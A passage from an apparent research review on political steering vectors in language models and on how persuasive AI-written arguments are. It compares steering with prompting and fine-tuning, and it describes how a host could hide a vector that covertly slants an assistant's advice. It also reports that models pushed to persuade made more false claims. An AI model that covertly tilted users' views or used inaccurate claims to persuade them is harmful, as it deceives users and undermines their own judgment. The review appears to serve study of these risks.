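The answer format can also change a model's apparent politics before anyone steers it. Gurgurov and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gave more ideological answers to open-ended questions than to multiple-choice ones, which often drew neutral replies or refusals. The free-text results matter more for persuasion, but they are weaker evidence because Kim and colleagues scored slant rather than position, and Tam didn't report scores.

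### Why the push sometimes goes backward

The best evidence on failures comes from Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They tested difference-of-means vectors on Llama 2 7B, using 36 sets of two-option questions. For each set, they built a vector from 250 questions and measured whether it raised or lowered the odds of the intended answer on 500 others.

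The vectors worked on average, but steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% in one set to 50% in another, where steering did no better than chance at moving answers the intended way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the longer thesis on the same experiments, lists sets on political liberalism, LGBTQ rights and abortion among the 36. In the six sets where steering worked best, about 10% to 23% of answers still moved the wrong way, depending on how Braun had written the prompts used to build the vectors.

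For example, suppose a researcher builds a vector from three questions, and the differences between the two answers' activations are the single numbers 3, 3 and −3. The average is 1, so steering always pushes in the positive direction, which helps on the first two questions and hurts on the third. The average is also much smaller in magnitude than the differences because they partly cancel.

Braun found this kind of cancellation in the real activations. The individual differences were typically about twice as long as their average vector in the sets that steered best, and more than four times as long in the worst sets. The individual differences had similar lengths across sets, so the worst sets did poorly because their differences pointed in different directions.

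How well the two sides separate along the steering vector also predicts success. The thesis measures this as

d′ = |m₁ − m₂| / √((s₁² + s₂²)/2)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average positions of the two sides along the vector, and s₁² and s₂² are their variances. When d′ is large, the two sides form distinct clusters, and a fixed push can carry most activations from one to the other. When it is small, the clusters overlap and the same push is wrong for many of them. Tam reports a value of 1.94 on a nearly identical measure for her partisan direction, so Republican and Democratic tweets sit almost two standard deviations apart, with some overlap.

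More data would not have fixed the failures, because for most sets the vector had nearly stopped changing after about 150 questions. Better prompts did not help much either. Braun and colleagues tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, some with instructions and worked examples, and none was clearly best. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, but the sets that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt were usually hard to steer with the others.

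These results all come from multiple-choice questions, one 2023 model and one way of building vectors. In the hard sets, a fitted direction could still separate the two sides almost perfectly, even though they overlapped along the difference of means. Kim et al. and Tam steered along fitted directions, so their failure rates could be lower than a third, but neither reports a comparable figure.

"Left" and "right" each combine views that don't have to go together, so a vector for either can capture a different view from the one intended. Hu and colleagues built separate vectors for economic, diplomatic, civil and social views. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the vector for economic equality, a left-wing idea, had a correlation of 0.85 with the vector for state authority, which they class as right-wing. By layer 28 the correlation was −0.17. With some methods, steering toward equality in the early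 layers could therefore also make a model sound more authoritarian.

A single direction may also miss part of what makes text partisan. When Tam removed her partisan direction from the activations, the model wrote a neutral biography of Bernie Sanders but still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care". She suggests that partisanship may occupy several dimensions, or that later layers rebuild what she removed. Later layers can also block steering. Hu and colleagues examined the most likely next word at each layer when Mistral 7B judged a tax on the rich. Under rightward steering the top word was "negative", but it changed to "subject" in the last two layers, apparently the start of a reply that the question is subjective.

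The same steering-vector method can have opposite effects in two models. Zhang asked steered models to label political statements as liberal or conservative. When steered to the left, Llama 2 labeled more statements as conservative, as a reader who had moved left might. Llama 3.1 8B did the reverse at four of the five settings for the number of attention heads. A method that works on one model therefore needs to be tested again on another.

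### Larger models and longer arguments

All of these political steering experiments used models with at most nine billion parameters, and most used seven or eight billion. Someone planning a real campaign could choose a much larger model. The closest evidence on larger models comes from Bigelow and colleagues, who found that their formula for steering held equally well in a 70-billion-parameter model, but they tested it on short answers about personality.

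There is limited evidence both ways on whether larger models are easier to steer. Hu and colleagues found that left and right separate more clearly in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model than in one with three billion. Clearer separation predicts more successful steering, so larger models might be easier to steer. But Gurgurov and colleagues found that larger models start further to the left and, in most cases, vary less between languages, so moving them to the right might take stronger steering. Tam adds that larger models could spread partisanship over several layers, and that later safety training could remove the behavior she saw. It seems more likely than not that larger models also have a steerable political direction, but how precisely it would control a position is unknown.

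These studies also never had readers judge whether a whole steered essay takes the assigned side, sticks to it, answers objections and gets its facts right. Kim and colleagues checked whether their essays were coherent and how liberal or conservative they sounded, and the samples they printed are about a hundred words long. Zhang tested short, single replies, and the Political Compass answers contain no argument to assess. If essays were scored only on slant, the one that endorsed same-sex marriage and then rejected it could still count as a success.

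## What steering adds to prompting and fine-tuning

Someone who wants an essay against a carbon tax can ask a model for one. In *How Far Will They Go?* (2026), Ruiz, Serbina and colleagues asked 31 open models for short political posts. The average match to the requested position was 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was higher for left-leaning positions. Instructions also change how models answer questionnaires. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), adding a right-authoritarian description to the prompt moved every tested model in the intended direction. Steering vectors have not worked as consistently.

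So a misuser gains from steering only if it does something that a typed request or fine-tuning doesn't, or does it better.

### Testing a vector against its rival

Researchers usually check a steering vector by comparing the steered text with unsteered text and with text steered by random vectors. These comparisons can show that the vector has an effect, but not that the effect comes from the concept the vector is named after. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) added a comparison with text steered by a vector built the same way for a rival concept, a stricter check they call the competing-target test.

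The researchers steered three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3.5 9B) toward two rival ethical theories. Kantian deontology judges an act by the rule it follows, and act utilitarianism judges it by the welfare it produces. Using 64 moral dilemmas, the researchers recorded each model's activations under a neutral instruction to give a decision with reasons, and again under an instruction to apply one of the theories. The differences between the two sets of activations gave a vector for that theory. The researchers tried three ways of computing the vector and two steering strengths, for six configurations per model.

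Another language model then scored each response for both theories. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria, such as whether the response applied the theory to the situation at hand, and the total divided by six gave a score between 0 and 1. Two quantities follow from these scores:

selectivity = change in the target's score − change in the rival's score

specificity = target's score with its own vector − target's score with the rival's vector

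Suppose the Kantian vector raises the Kantian score from 0.5 to 0.7. If the utilitarian vector also raises it to 0.7, the specificity is zero, because the increase isn't particular to the Kantian vector. Xu and Sun set the smallest useful specificity at 1/12, which is half a point out of the six.

On eight new dilemmas, telling the model which theory to apply raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, with a selectivity between 0.74 and 0.98. The vectors moved both scores in much the same way. Their selectivity was below the 1/12 margin in all 18 configurations, and the highest upper confidence bound was 0.05. The researchers repeated one configuration on 24 more dilemmas and got the same result.

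One dilemma concerned a teacher who suspects a student of cheating and could either follow school policy or falsify evidence. OLMo's unsteered answer scored 0.83 for both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. The Kantian instruction changed the Kantian score to 1.00 and the utilitarian score to 0.00, while neither vector changed either score.

One weakness of the scores is that a second AI evaluator agreed only loosely with the first on how Kantian a response was, although it put the configurations it checked in the same classes. Some of the evidence doesn't depend on an evaluator. At the higher strength, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced word-for-word identical responses in 5% of pairs in Llama, 8% in OLMo and 31% in Qwen, while the two instructions never produced identical responses.

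### Why the two vectors did the same thing

Xu and Sun split each vector into a part that the two theories share, s, and a part that tells them apart, d:

v(Kantian) = s + d

v(utilitarian) = s − d

If the vectors have equal length, d accounts for (1 − c)/2 of each one's squared length, where c is their cosine similarity (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular). This share was 5% in Llama, where c was 0.90, and 5–8% across the three models. Most of each vector pointed the same way as the vector for an instruction to apply some ethical framework without naming one.

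The main experiment used fairly gentle steering, with vectors at most half as long as the typical difference between the activations under the two instructions. Stronger steering helped a little, but even with vectors up to twice as long as that difference, no pair recovered more than about a sixth of the selectivity of prompting. Steering along d alone worked better, recovering about a tenth of that selectivity at d's natural length and between a quarter and four tenths at greater lengths that still left the text usable.

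The same method did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one. Those two vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.5, so they shared much less. At twice its natural length, each vector moved the text toward its own tone, with a specificity of 0.22 to 0.28, well above the margin. Even so, steering was at most 40% as selective as prompting.

Another experiment suggests why the instruction was so much stronger. At every layer, the researchers replaced the activations at the last token of a neutral prompt with those from a prompt that asked for one of the theories. This reproduced the probabilities for the next token, but the full response showed almost none of the selectivity that prompting produced. A model prompted with an instruction can draw on the instruction's tokens throughout its response, and changing the activations at one position doesn't supply those tokens.

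### Political vectors

A vector for one side of a political question could fail in the same way if a researcher built it by contrasting text for that side with neutral text. Vectors for and against a carbon tax might then both mostly represent "write an argument about the carbon tax".

The political vectors in published studies, including those of Gurgurov and colleagues, mostly avoid this problem because they contrast the two sides directly. The "politically-liberal" vector in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* contrasts an instruction to answer as a liberal with one to answer as someone who values limited government and free markets. The shared part, s, cancels in such vectors, since (s + d) − (s − d) = 2d. They therefore correspond to d, which separated the ethical theories somewhat, but much less than an instruction did.

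Whether a political vector behaves more like the tone vectors or the ethical ones probably depends on what the operator uses it for. General left–right slant resembles tone because it affects word choice and emphasis throughout a text, and steering shifts it on average. A position on a particular policy is more like an ethical theory, because opposing essays can share a topic, a form and much of their vocabulary and differ mainly in the reasons they give. Tam's steered texts on repealing Obamacare fit this distinction, since they sounded as if they came from different parties but reached the same conclusion. Xu and Sun say their test would also work for political perspectives, but they didn't run it on any.

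A vector's name can mislead in other ways. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) used ready-made vectors for general roles to make two models agree less with users' opinions. The Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge vectors had on average 68% of the effect of a purpose-built vector in one model and 98% in the other, so an operator may not need to build a vector for each purpose. But vectors for agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper didn't reliably make the models more agreeable. Steering toward the Contrarian vector reduced agreement in one model, while steering away from it reduced agreement in the other.

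### Benchmark comparisons with prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of steering with prompting and fine-tuning. It tested how well each method could work 500 concepts into answers to ordinary requests, using two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. An AI judge gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero.

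Prompting scored 0.894 on average. The best steering method, which used a vector trained to produce the wanted responses, scored 0.543, and the difference of means scored 0.239. A linear probe, the type of direction that did well in the political studies, scored only 0.098, though those studies fitted and applied their probes differently. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.07 on the larger one, while the difference of means stayed at 0.24.

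Later work has narrowed the gap by training better vectors. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, but Heyman and Vandeputte found that an instruction changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They trained a steering method to imitate the effect of a prompt, with a separate strength for each token and a vector at every layer.

| Test | Prompting | Difference of means | Best trained steering |
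|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, both Gemma 2 models (0–2) | 0.894 | 0.239 | 0.543 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte, same benchmark, Gemma 2 9B, one layer's concepts (0–2) | 1.075 | 0.322 | 1.120 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte, personality traits, Llama 3.1 8B (0–100) | 95.7 | 30.2 | 96.4 |

The trained method slightly beats prompting in the last two rows. But its training data are responses that a model wrote when prompted to show the concept or trait. For the personality traits, that model was the same one being steered. An operator who can collect such responses therefore already has a prompt that works.

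Steering can also supplement a prompt. With a trained vector added, Mistral 7B followed 85.5% of formatting instructions, up from 61.8% with the prompt alone, though its coherence score fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100. Gemma 2 9B improved from 85.7% to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence.

These benchmarks don't measure political positions, but their results are relevant to them. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested targets at three levels of detail. A broad target might be to express autonomy, and its most detailed version to use the word "self-authored". On Gemma 2 9B, with scores from 0 to 4, difference-of-means steering scored 2.76 on the broadest targets and 0.07 on the most detailed, while prompting stayed around 3. A general slant is a broad target, but a campaign usually wants its own arguments in the text, and a particular argument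 or slogan is a detailed target.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100). It scored lower on recognizable character types, which included vegan advocates, pirates and athletes (67.1 against 88.7), and lowest on imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Steered text also averaged only 49.3 for coherence, against about 88 for prompted text. Arguing a case takes facts and a consistent point of view, so the results for character types are probably a better guide to advocacy than those for personality traits.

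### Comparisons with fine-tuning

There are fewer comparisons with fine-tuning, as *From Weights to Activations* (2026) points out. In Wu and colleagues' tests on the smaller Gemma model, fine-tuning all the weights scored 0.68, close to the 0.71 for prompting and far above the difference of means. But they ran full fine-tuning on only 20 of the 500 concepts. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small correction to the weights, averaged 0.615 across both models.

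The gap between steering and fine-tuning can be much smaller on other tasks. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen 2.5 7B scored 95.0 on an English logic test when steered and 98.6 when fine-tuned. But a logic test has right answers, so this result is weak evidence of how well steering works for arguing a political position. Developers can also fine-tune small models specifically to persuade, not just to take a particular side.

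### What each method costs

A steering vector for Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, which take up about 8 KB at two bytes each. The model's eight billion weights take up about 16 GB, roughly two million times as much.

Steering also needs very little computation. For each token, the model performs about two arithmetic operations per weight, or 16 billion in total. Adding a vector at one layer adds 4,096 operations, or about one for every four million.

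Prompts are even smaller, at about 600 bytes for a 100-word instruction. Reading the instruction takes roughly as much computation as reading any other 100 words, and a server can do that work once and reuse the result for every request that begins with the same instruction. The table shows how storage grows with the number of viewpoints. The LoRA row assumes a small correction to one weight matrix in each of the 32 layers.

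| Method | One viewpoint | 1,000 viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 100-word prompt | 0.6 KB | 0.6 MB |
| Steering vector | 8 KB | 8 MB |
| Small LoRA correction | 4 MB | 4 GB |
| Fully fine-tuned copy | 16 GB | 16 TB |

Steering takes much less storage than keeping a separate fine-tuned model for every viewpoint. Its storage advantage over LoRA matters much less in practice, because LoRA's 4 GB fits on an ordinary memory stick. It has no storage advantage over prompting.

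Building a vector is also cheap. Wu and colleagues used 144 examples per concept, generated for less than $0.00006 each, or under a cent per concept. But the operator also has to choose a layer and a strength and check the output, while a prompt takes a minute to write. So for an operator with a list of positions to argue, low cost is a reason to avoid full fine-tuning but not to choose steering over prompting.

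### Finer control of strength

An operator can set the steering strength α to any value. Prompts can also vary the intensity of a viewpoint, though they seem to offer only a few steps. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) describes system prompts that give a model a political persona at three levels of intensity, from moderate to radical or hardline.

The steering strength α can still be adjusted in smaller steps than the wording of a prompt. Because α predicts the slant of a single essay poorly, these small adjustments would mostly show up in the average over many answers. They are therefore more useful to a host that wants to tilt millions of answers slightly than to an operator who needs each post to argue the intended view. A single copy of the model could serve users at different strengths, or with several vectors combined.

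### No visible instruction

Steering leaves no instruction in the prompt. This hardly matters to an operator, whose readers never see the prompt, but it matters more to a host, whose system prompt can leak. Fine-tuning also leaves no instruction in the prompt, but a host can switch a steering vector on or off for each request without loading different weights.

*Advising or Convincing?* (2026), which studies advice that covertly favors the model's own opinion, has the closest evidence on the host case. The researchers built a vector from the difference between a model's activations when it agreed with a user's request and when it disagreed. Steering the model against its own side made its advice favor the other side in all five subject areas tested. The researchers suggest using the method to remove slant from a model's advice, but a host could also use it to add slant.

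When a user asks for an argument for one side, the models already argue that side faithfully. The researchers conclude that a model's own position affects its output only in the kinds of request where the model draws on that position. This kind of steering would therefore matter most when people ask for advice without saying which side they want to hear.

Users may also be able to override a hidden vector without knowing it is there. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), vectors for personality traits changed a model's answers to a questionnaire. But when the system prompt described an extroverted character, the answers followed that description at every steering strength. Bigelow and colleagues likewise found that an opposing prompt can cancel steering. A host's vector might therefore have little effect when a user asks for the opposing case.

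### Models that stop following requests

Steering might be most useful on a model that no longer responds to requests for a particular viewpoint. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) showed how training can cause this. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions to fine-tune three models, including a Llama 3.1 model, toward one side of cultural-value disagreements such as individualism versus collectivism.

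At first the models could answer from either side when a prompt described it. As training continued, they increasingly answered from the trained side regardless of the prompt, even on topics left out of the training. By the end, Llama could answer from both sides on request for almost none of the questions.

The models had also become unable to identify which answer matched the opposing view, and most of their failures weren't refusals. A little further training on this identification task alone raised Llama's ability to follow requests for either side from near zero to over 90%, and the model largely kept its trained default.

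Dierking and colleagues didn't test whether a steering vector would do the same. A vector might bring back the missing view if the activations still differ between the two sides, but if training has blurred that difference, there may be no useful direction left to add.

Steering may also rarely be needed. The researchers trained their models on a deliberately one-sided signal and don't claim that released models behave this way. The loss came later in free-form answers than in multiple-choice questions, and some models could still argue for the opposing side after they had stopped choosing it. An operator who encountered such a model could download a different one.

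## Whether AI-written arguments change people's minds

AI-written arguments can change people's opinions, often by several percentage points after one message or a short conversation. Nearly all the evidence comes from survey experiments in which researchers prompted a model to persuade, fine-tuned it, or picked out its most persuasive replies. Apparently no published experiment has measured people's opinions on an issue after showing them arguments from a model under viewpoint steering. Estimates of how persuasive such arguments would be therefore rely on experiments with other kinds of AI text.

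### Steered text that people have read

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study. The researchers trained a steering vector for sociability, applied it to Llama 3.1 70B, and had 3,534 British adults talk to the model. At the lowest of five settings, its replies were cold and formal. At the highest, they included jokes, descriptions of feelings and claims to have had experiences. Of the participants, 2,028 talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and the rest did so once. Some discussed personal matters and others discussed UK policy.

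The researchers preferred steering to prompting because they could vary its strength in small steps, and because participants couldn't easily change the model's manner through conversation. In a trial with 297 people, the model came across as more sociable as the steering strength rose, with no significant loss of coherence. The political vectors in smaller models did worse, although sociability is largely a matter of tone, which steering controls relatively well.

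After four weeks, people who had talked to the sociable versions believed more strongly that AI really is conscious than people who had talked to the cold versions, scoring 4.9 points higher on a scale of that belief. A single conversation had no detectable effect. So steered text can change a belief, though here the model wasn't arguing for it. The sociable versions talked as if they had feelings, and some people may have believed them. The results cover attachment, well-being and beliefs about AI, but not people's opinions on the policies they discussed.

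People became most attached to the model when it was steered at half the maximum strength. Full strength put them off, even though the text stayed coherent. Strong steering with a political vector might also produce text so slanted that it puts readers off before it becomes unreadable.

In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), 190 people gave more than 7,000 ratings to text steered toward six basic emotions. They noticed the emotion growing stronger for five of the six. They also found the text harder to understand once the steering passed a fairly low strength, which varied by emotion. Ratings by AI models followed much the same pattern, which supports the common practice of using AI judges to check whether steered text is clear. The study did not measure whether the text was persuasive.

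Experiments with prompted models show how people respond to a text, and readers don't see how the operator produced it. If a steered model wrote the same 200 words as a prompted one, they should persuade equally well. But the experiments don't show that a steered model would write those words.

### Messages and conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them of it, and rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average rating afterward and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. People could leave after two exchanges but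 stayed for seven on average, which took about nine minutes.

Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points (41%) more than a message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points (52%). These figures imply that the messages alone moved opinion by about 7 points, roughly two thirds of the effect of a whole conversation.

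This difference favors a host, because its users already talk with its assistant. An operator who publishes slanted articles or posts is using the less persuasive format, unless readers reply and the model answers them.

Larger models were more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training computation adding about 1.6 points. But the final stages of training mattered at least as much. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in those stages were 3.5 points apart. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model used in much of the steering research, had an effect of about 6 points, compared with nearly 12 for the more persuasive version of GPT-4o. Someone who uses a small open-weight model because it is easy to steer therefore loses some persuasive power.

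All these figures come from paid volunteers who had agreed to focus on a political conversation. They measure an argument's effect on people who read it. Most people who scroll past a post won't read it that closely, if at all.

### Arguing a side and just answering

A host could tilt an assistant so slightly that it never openly argues for anything. The effect of this on people's opinions has to be tested separately from the effect of an AI that argues openly. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared the two, but with prompts instead of activation steering.

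The researchers first had 43 models answer political survey questions. For each of four topics (gun control, immigration, policing and taxes), they picked the models whose answers leaned furthest left or right. Then 1,523 Americans considered a policy proposal on each topic. Before choosing to support or oppose it, a participant might talk to one of these models for three minutes. Some models had a system prompt telling them to argue their assigned side, while others were told only to stay on topic and behave naturally. The researchers also included a model that presented both sides and a control condition with no conversation.

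Models instructed to argue a side moved people toward it by 10.6 percentage points more than models that behaved naturally. The natural conversations had no detectable effect (an estimated −0.2 points), and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would be meaningful.

Flattery probably doesn't explain the 10.6-point shift, because participants hadn't told the model their views beforehand and the researchers had fixed the side it would argue. The model that presented both sides didn't move people, so a political conversation alone wasn't enough.

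The result is reassuring about the ordinary lean of today's assistants, but it doesn't show that a deliberate slight slant would be harmless. The researchers chose the natural models by their survey answers, and a lean in survey answers may hardly show in a conversation. They also gave several models 883 political questions that users had asked ChatGPT, and a panel of AI judges rated 64% to 81% of the answers neutral, depending on the model. The natural conversations may therefore have contained too little slant to change anyone's mind.

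A steering vector could put an assistant anywhere between its natural behavior and open advocacy. Nobody has measured how much users' opinions change at different points in that range. If only something close to advocacy changes minds, a host would need a slant that users can notice. But if the effect rises steadily from zero, even a mild slant could change many minds on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

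### AI against human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI models against skilled human persuaders. The four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a model. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which ten policy positions everyone would argue, had paid time for research, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

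The table shows how much each group moved opinion compared with a nonpolitical chat, and how much further the AI models moved it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

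During coaching, the debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterward they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only about a point, which could be chance. The AI's 4.1-point lead over them comes from the round after coaching, and its lead before coaching, measured the same way, was 6.0 points.

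The AI lost its lead when the researchers held it to the debaters' message length and pace. Its messages normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Under the restrictions, the AI did as well as the coached debaters, give or take 1.7 points. So it was no better than a well-prepared expert at choosing what to say in about 50 words, but it could normally send more than five times as many words almost instantly.

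The setup also slowed the humans down. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI text out of the human conversations, so the debaters had to write every message from scratch. A real campaign could give its staff prepared answers, which might narrow the gap.

The AI also had an advantage when participants made a small decision about real money. In the fourth experiment, they could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a nonpolitical chat. Canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for years raised it by about 7 pence.

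*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) seems to contradict these results. It combined 12 comparisons from seven earlier studies, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was practically zero (g = 0.02, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.09), where g is the difference between two groups divided by the spread of scores within them.

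That number comes from comparing AI with human persuaders, rather than with no message. It means the two were about equally persuasive, not that AI had no effect. Matching human writers would be enough for a propagandist, who gains from AI mainly because it costs less than hiring them.

The remaining disagreement is over whether AI persuades better than people or only as well. Hölbling and colleagues ended their search in May 2025, and their review covers models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. The expert study used newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them a prompt that earlier experiments had found most persuasive.

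The format probably matters too. Seven of the 12 comparisons in the review used a single message, and five of those kept it under 200 words. A person can write 200 words about as well as a model can, so in a short message the AI gains little from being able to write more. The tie between the debaters and the slowed-down AI fits this explanation.

However, the review supports this only weakly. Conversations favored AI slightly more than single messages did, but the difference could easily be due to chance. It was large only in an analysis that also adjusted for the model and the subject. That analysis estimated five effects from just 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that such an analysis may be fitting noise.

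### Why more information persuades more

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) also compared ways of arguing by giving the models one of eight prompts. In the basic prompt, they told the model to be as persuasive as it could. In others, they recommended telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or asking about the listener's own experiences, a technique called deep canvassing.

The model was most persuasive when prompted to provide many facts and pieces of evidence. This prompt moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. The next-best prompt moved opinion by 1.4 points more than the basic one. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt.

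To find out why, the researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. Across all experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

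The number of claims was even more closely related to persuasion in the later comparison with experts. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that it accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness among 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, and that it predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Slowing the AI down cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

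This is good evidence that information matters, but it doesn't prove that the number of claims is the cause. Nobody varied only the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make a model sound more confident or stay on the subject. Slowing the AI down lowered people's ratings of its arguments by about 12 points, but it also lowered their enjoyment of the conversation by 6.

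Even if the number of claims is the cause, it could persuade people in several ways. Each claim might persuade a little. A longer list might be more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular reader. Or people might see many arguments and assume the case is strong. If the second explanation is right, varied arguments would be more persuasive, while under the third, a long list would be persuasive even if nobody read it closely.

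In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the most persuasive settings tended to be among the least accurate. With the information prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than its predecessor and also made more false claims.

False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. In one test, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) told the largest Llama 3.1 model to use made-up information. It was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, and if anything slightly less. This was a mild test, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The simplest explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to produce many claims runs out of good ones and adds bad ones.

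Readers also did not notice the false claims. In the study of experts, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had made things up. False claims left people feeling they had learned something as often as true ones did.

### Making a small model more persuasive

Operators can do more than improve the prompt to get persuasive text from a small open-weight model. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tried two other methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B.

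One method was to fine-tune the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. The gain was 0.3 points, which could be chance. The other method left the writing model unchanged. At each turn, that model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model, called a reward model, chose the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. The researchers had trained the reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations and their effects on opinion.

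Selecting replies in this way raised Llama 3.1 8B's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. The method suits models whose replies vary a lot. It added much less to commercial models, perhaps because their replies are more alike. Selection also lowered accuracy by about two points.

The researchers' conclusion that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems is partly right. The writer model was small, but the judge was GPT-4o, a large closed model, fine-tuned on data from tens of thousands of paid conversations. An operator would need substitutes for both the judge and the data. The 3-point gain is still a useful benchmark for steering, because nobody has shown that a viewpoint vector makes arguments more persuasive.

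Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, got a different result for fine-tuning. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B first on conspiracy websites, then on a collection of persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had changed minds more than the other. They kept a copy of the model after each of these three stages. Then 835 Americans read short texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico, from one of these models, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source. Every text except the neutral ones was tailored to the reader's background.

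Average opinion shifted by 0.10 on the study's scale after texts from the first stage and by 0.18 after texts from the second. The difference between the two stages is 0.30 standard deviations, a modest effect. The third stage added almost nothing. GPT-4 and the neutral text each shifted opinion by about 0.055.

The GPT-4 result is hard to reconcile with the 7-point effect of a GPT-4o message in the much larger British experiments. It also seems inconsistent with another analysis in the same paper, where GPT-4 clearly outperformed the neutral text at each of three starting attitudes. Dalmiere and colleagues didn't register their analysis in advance, and the data didn't meet some assumptions of the statistical test they had planned. The study is best read as tentative evidence that a small model can learn to write more persuasively.

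The two results on fine-tuning may be compatible. The British experiments started with a conversational model that had already been instructed to persuade, so it may have had little left to learn from examples. A model that had just been trained on text from conspiracy websites had more room to improve.

### How long the change lasts

One month after participants in the 2025 experiments talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained, which is unusually durable for a single political conversation.

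Most of the effect had faded after longer gaps. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) contacted their participants again. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

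Timing would therefore matter for a covert campaign. A conversation in the week before a vote could still have most of its effect on voting day, while one held the previous winter could have very little. An assistant that people use every day could also renew the effect before it fades. It is not known whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, but the sociability experiment gives some reason to expect that they do, since beliefs about AI consciousness shifted after a month of conversations but not after a single conversation.

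### What a steering vector might add or take away

If people are persuaded by many clear and relevant claims, a model has to find those claims and present them intelligibly, as well as argue for the intended side. A viewpoint vector directly controls only which side the model argues for, and it may make the model worse at finding and presenting claims.

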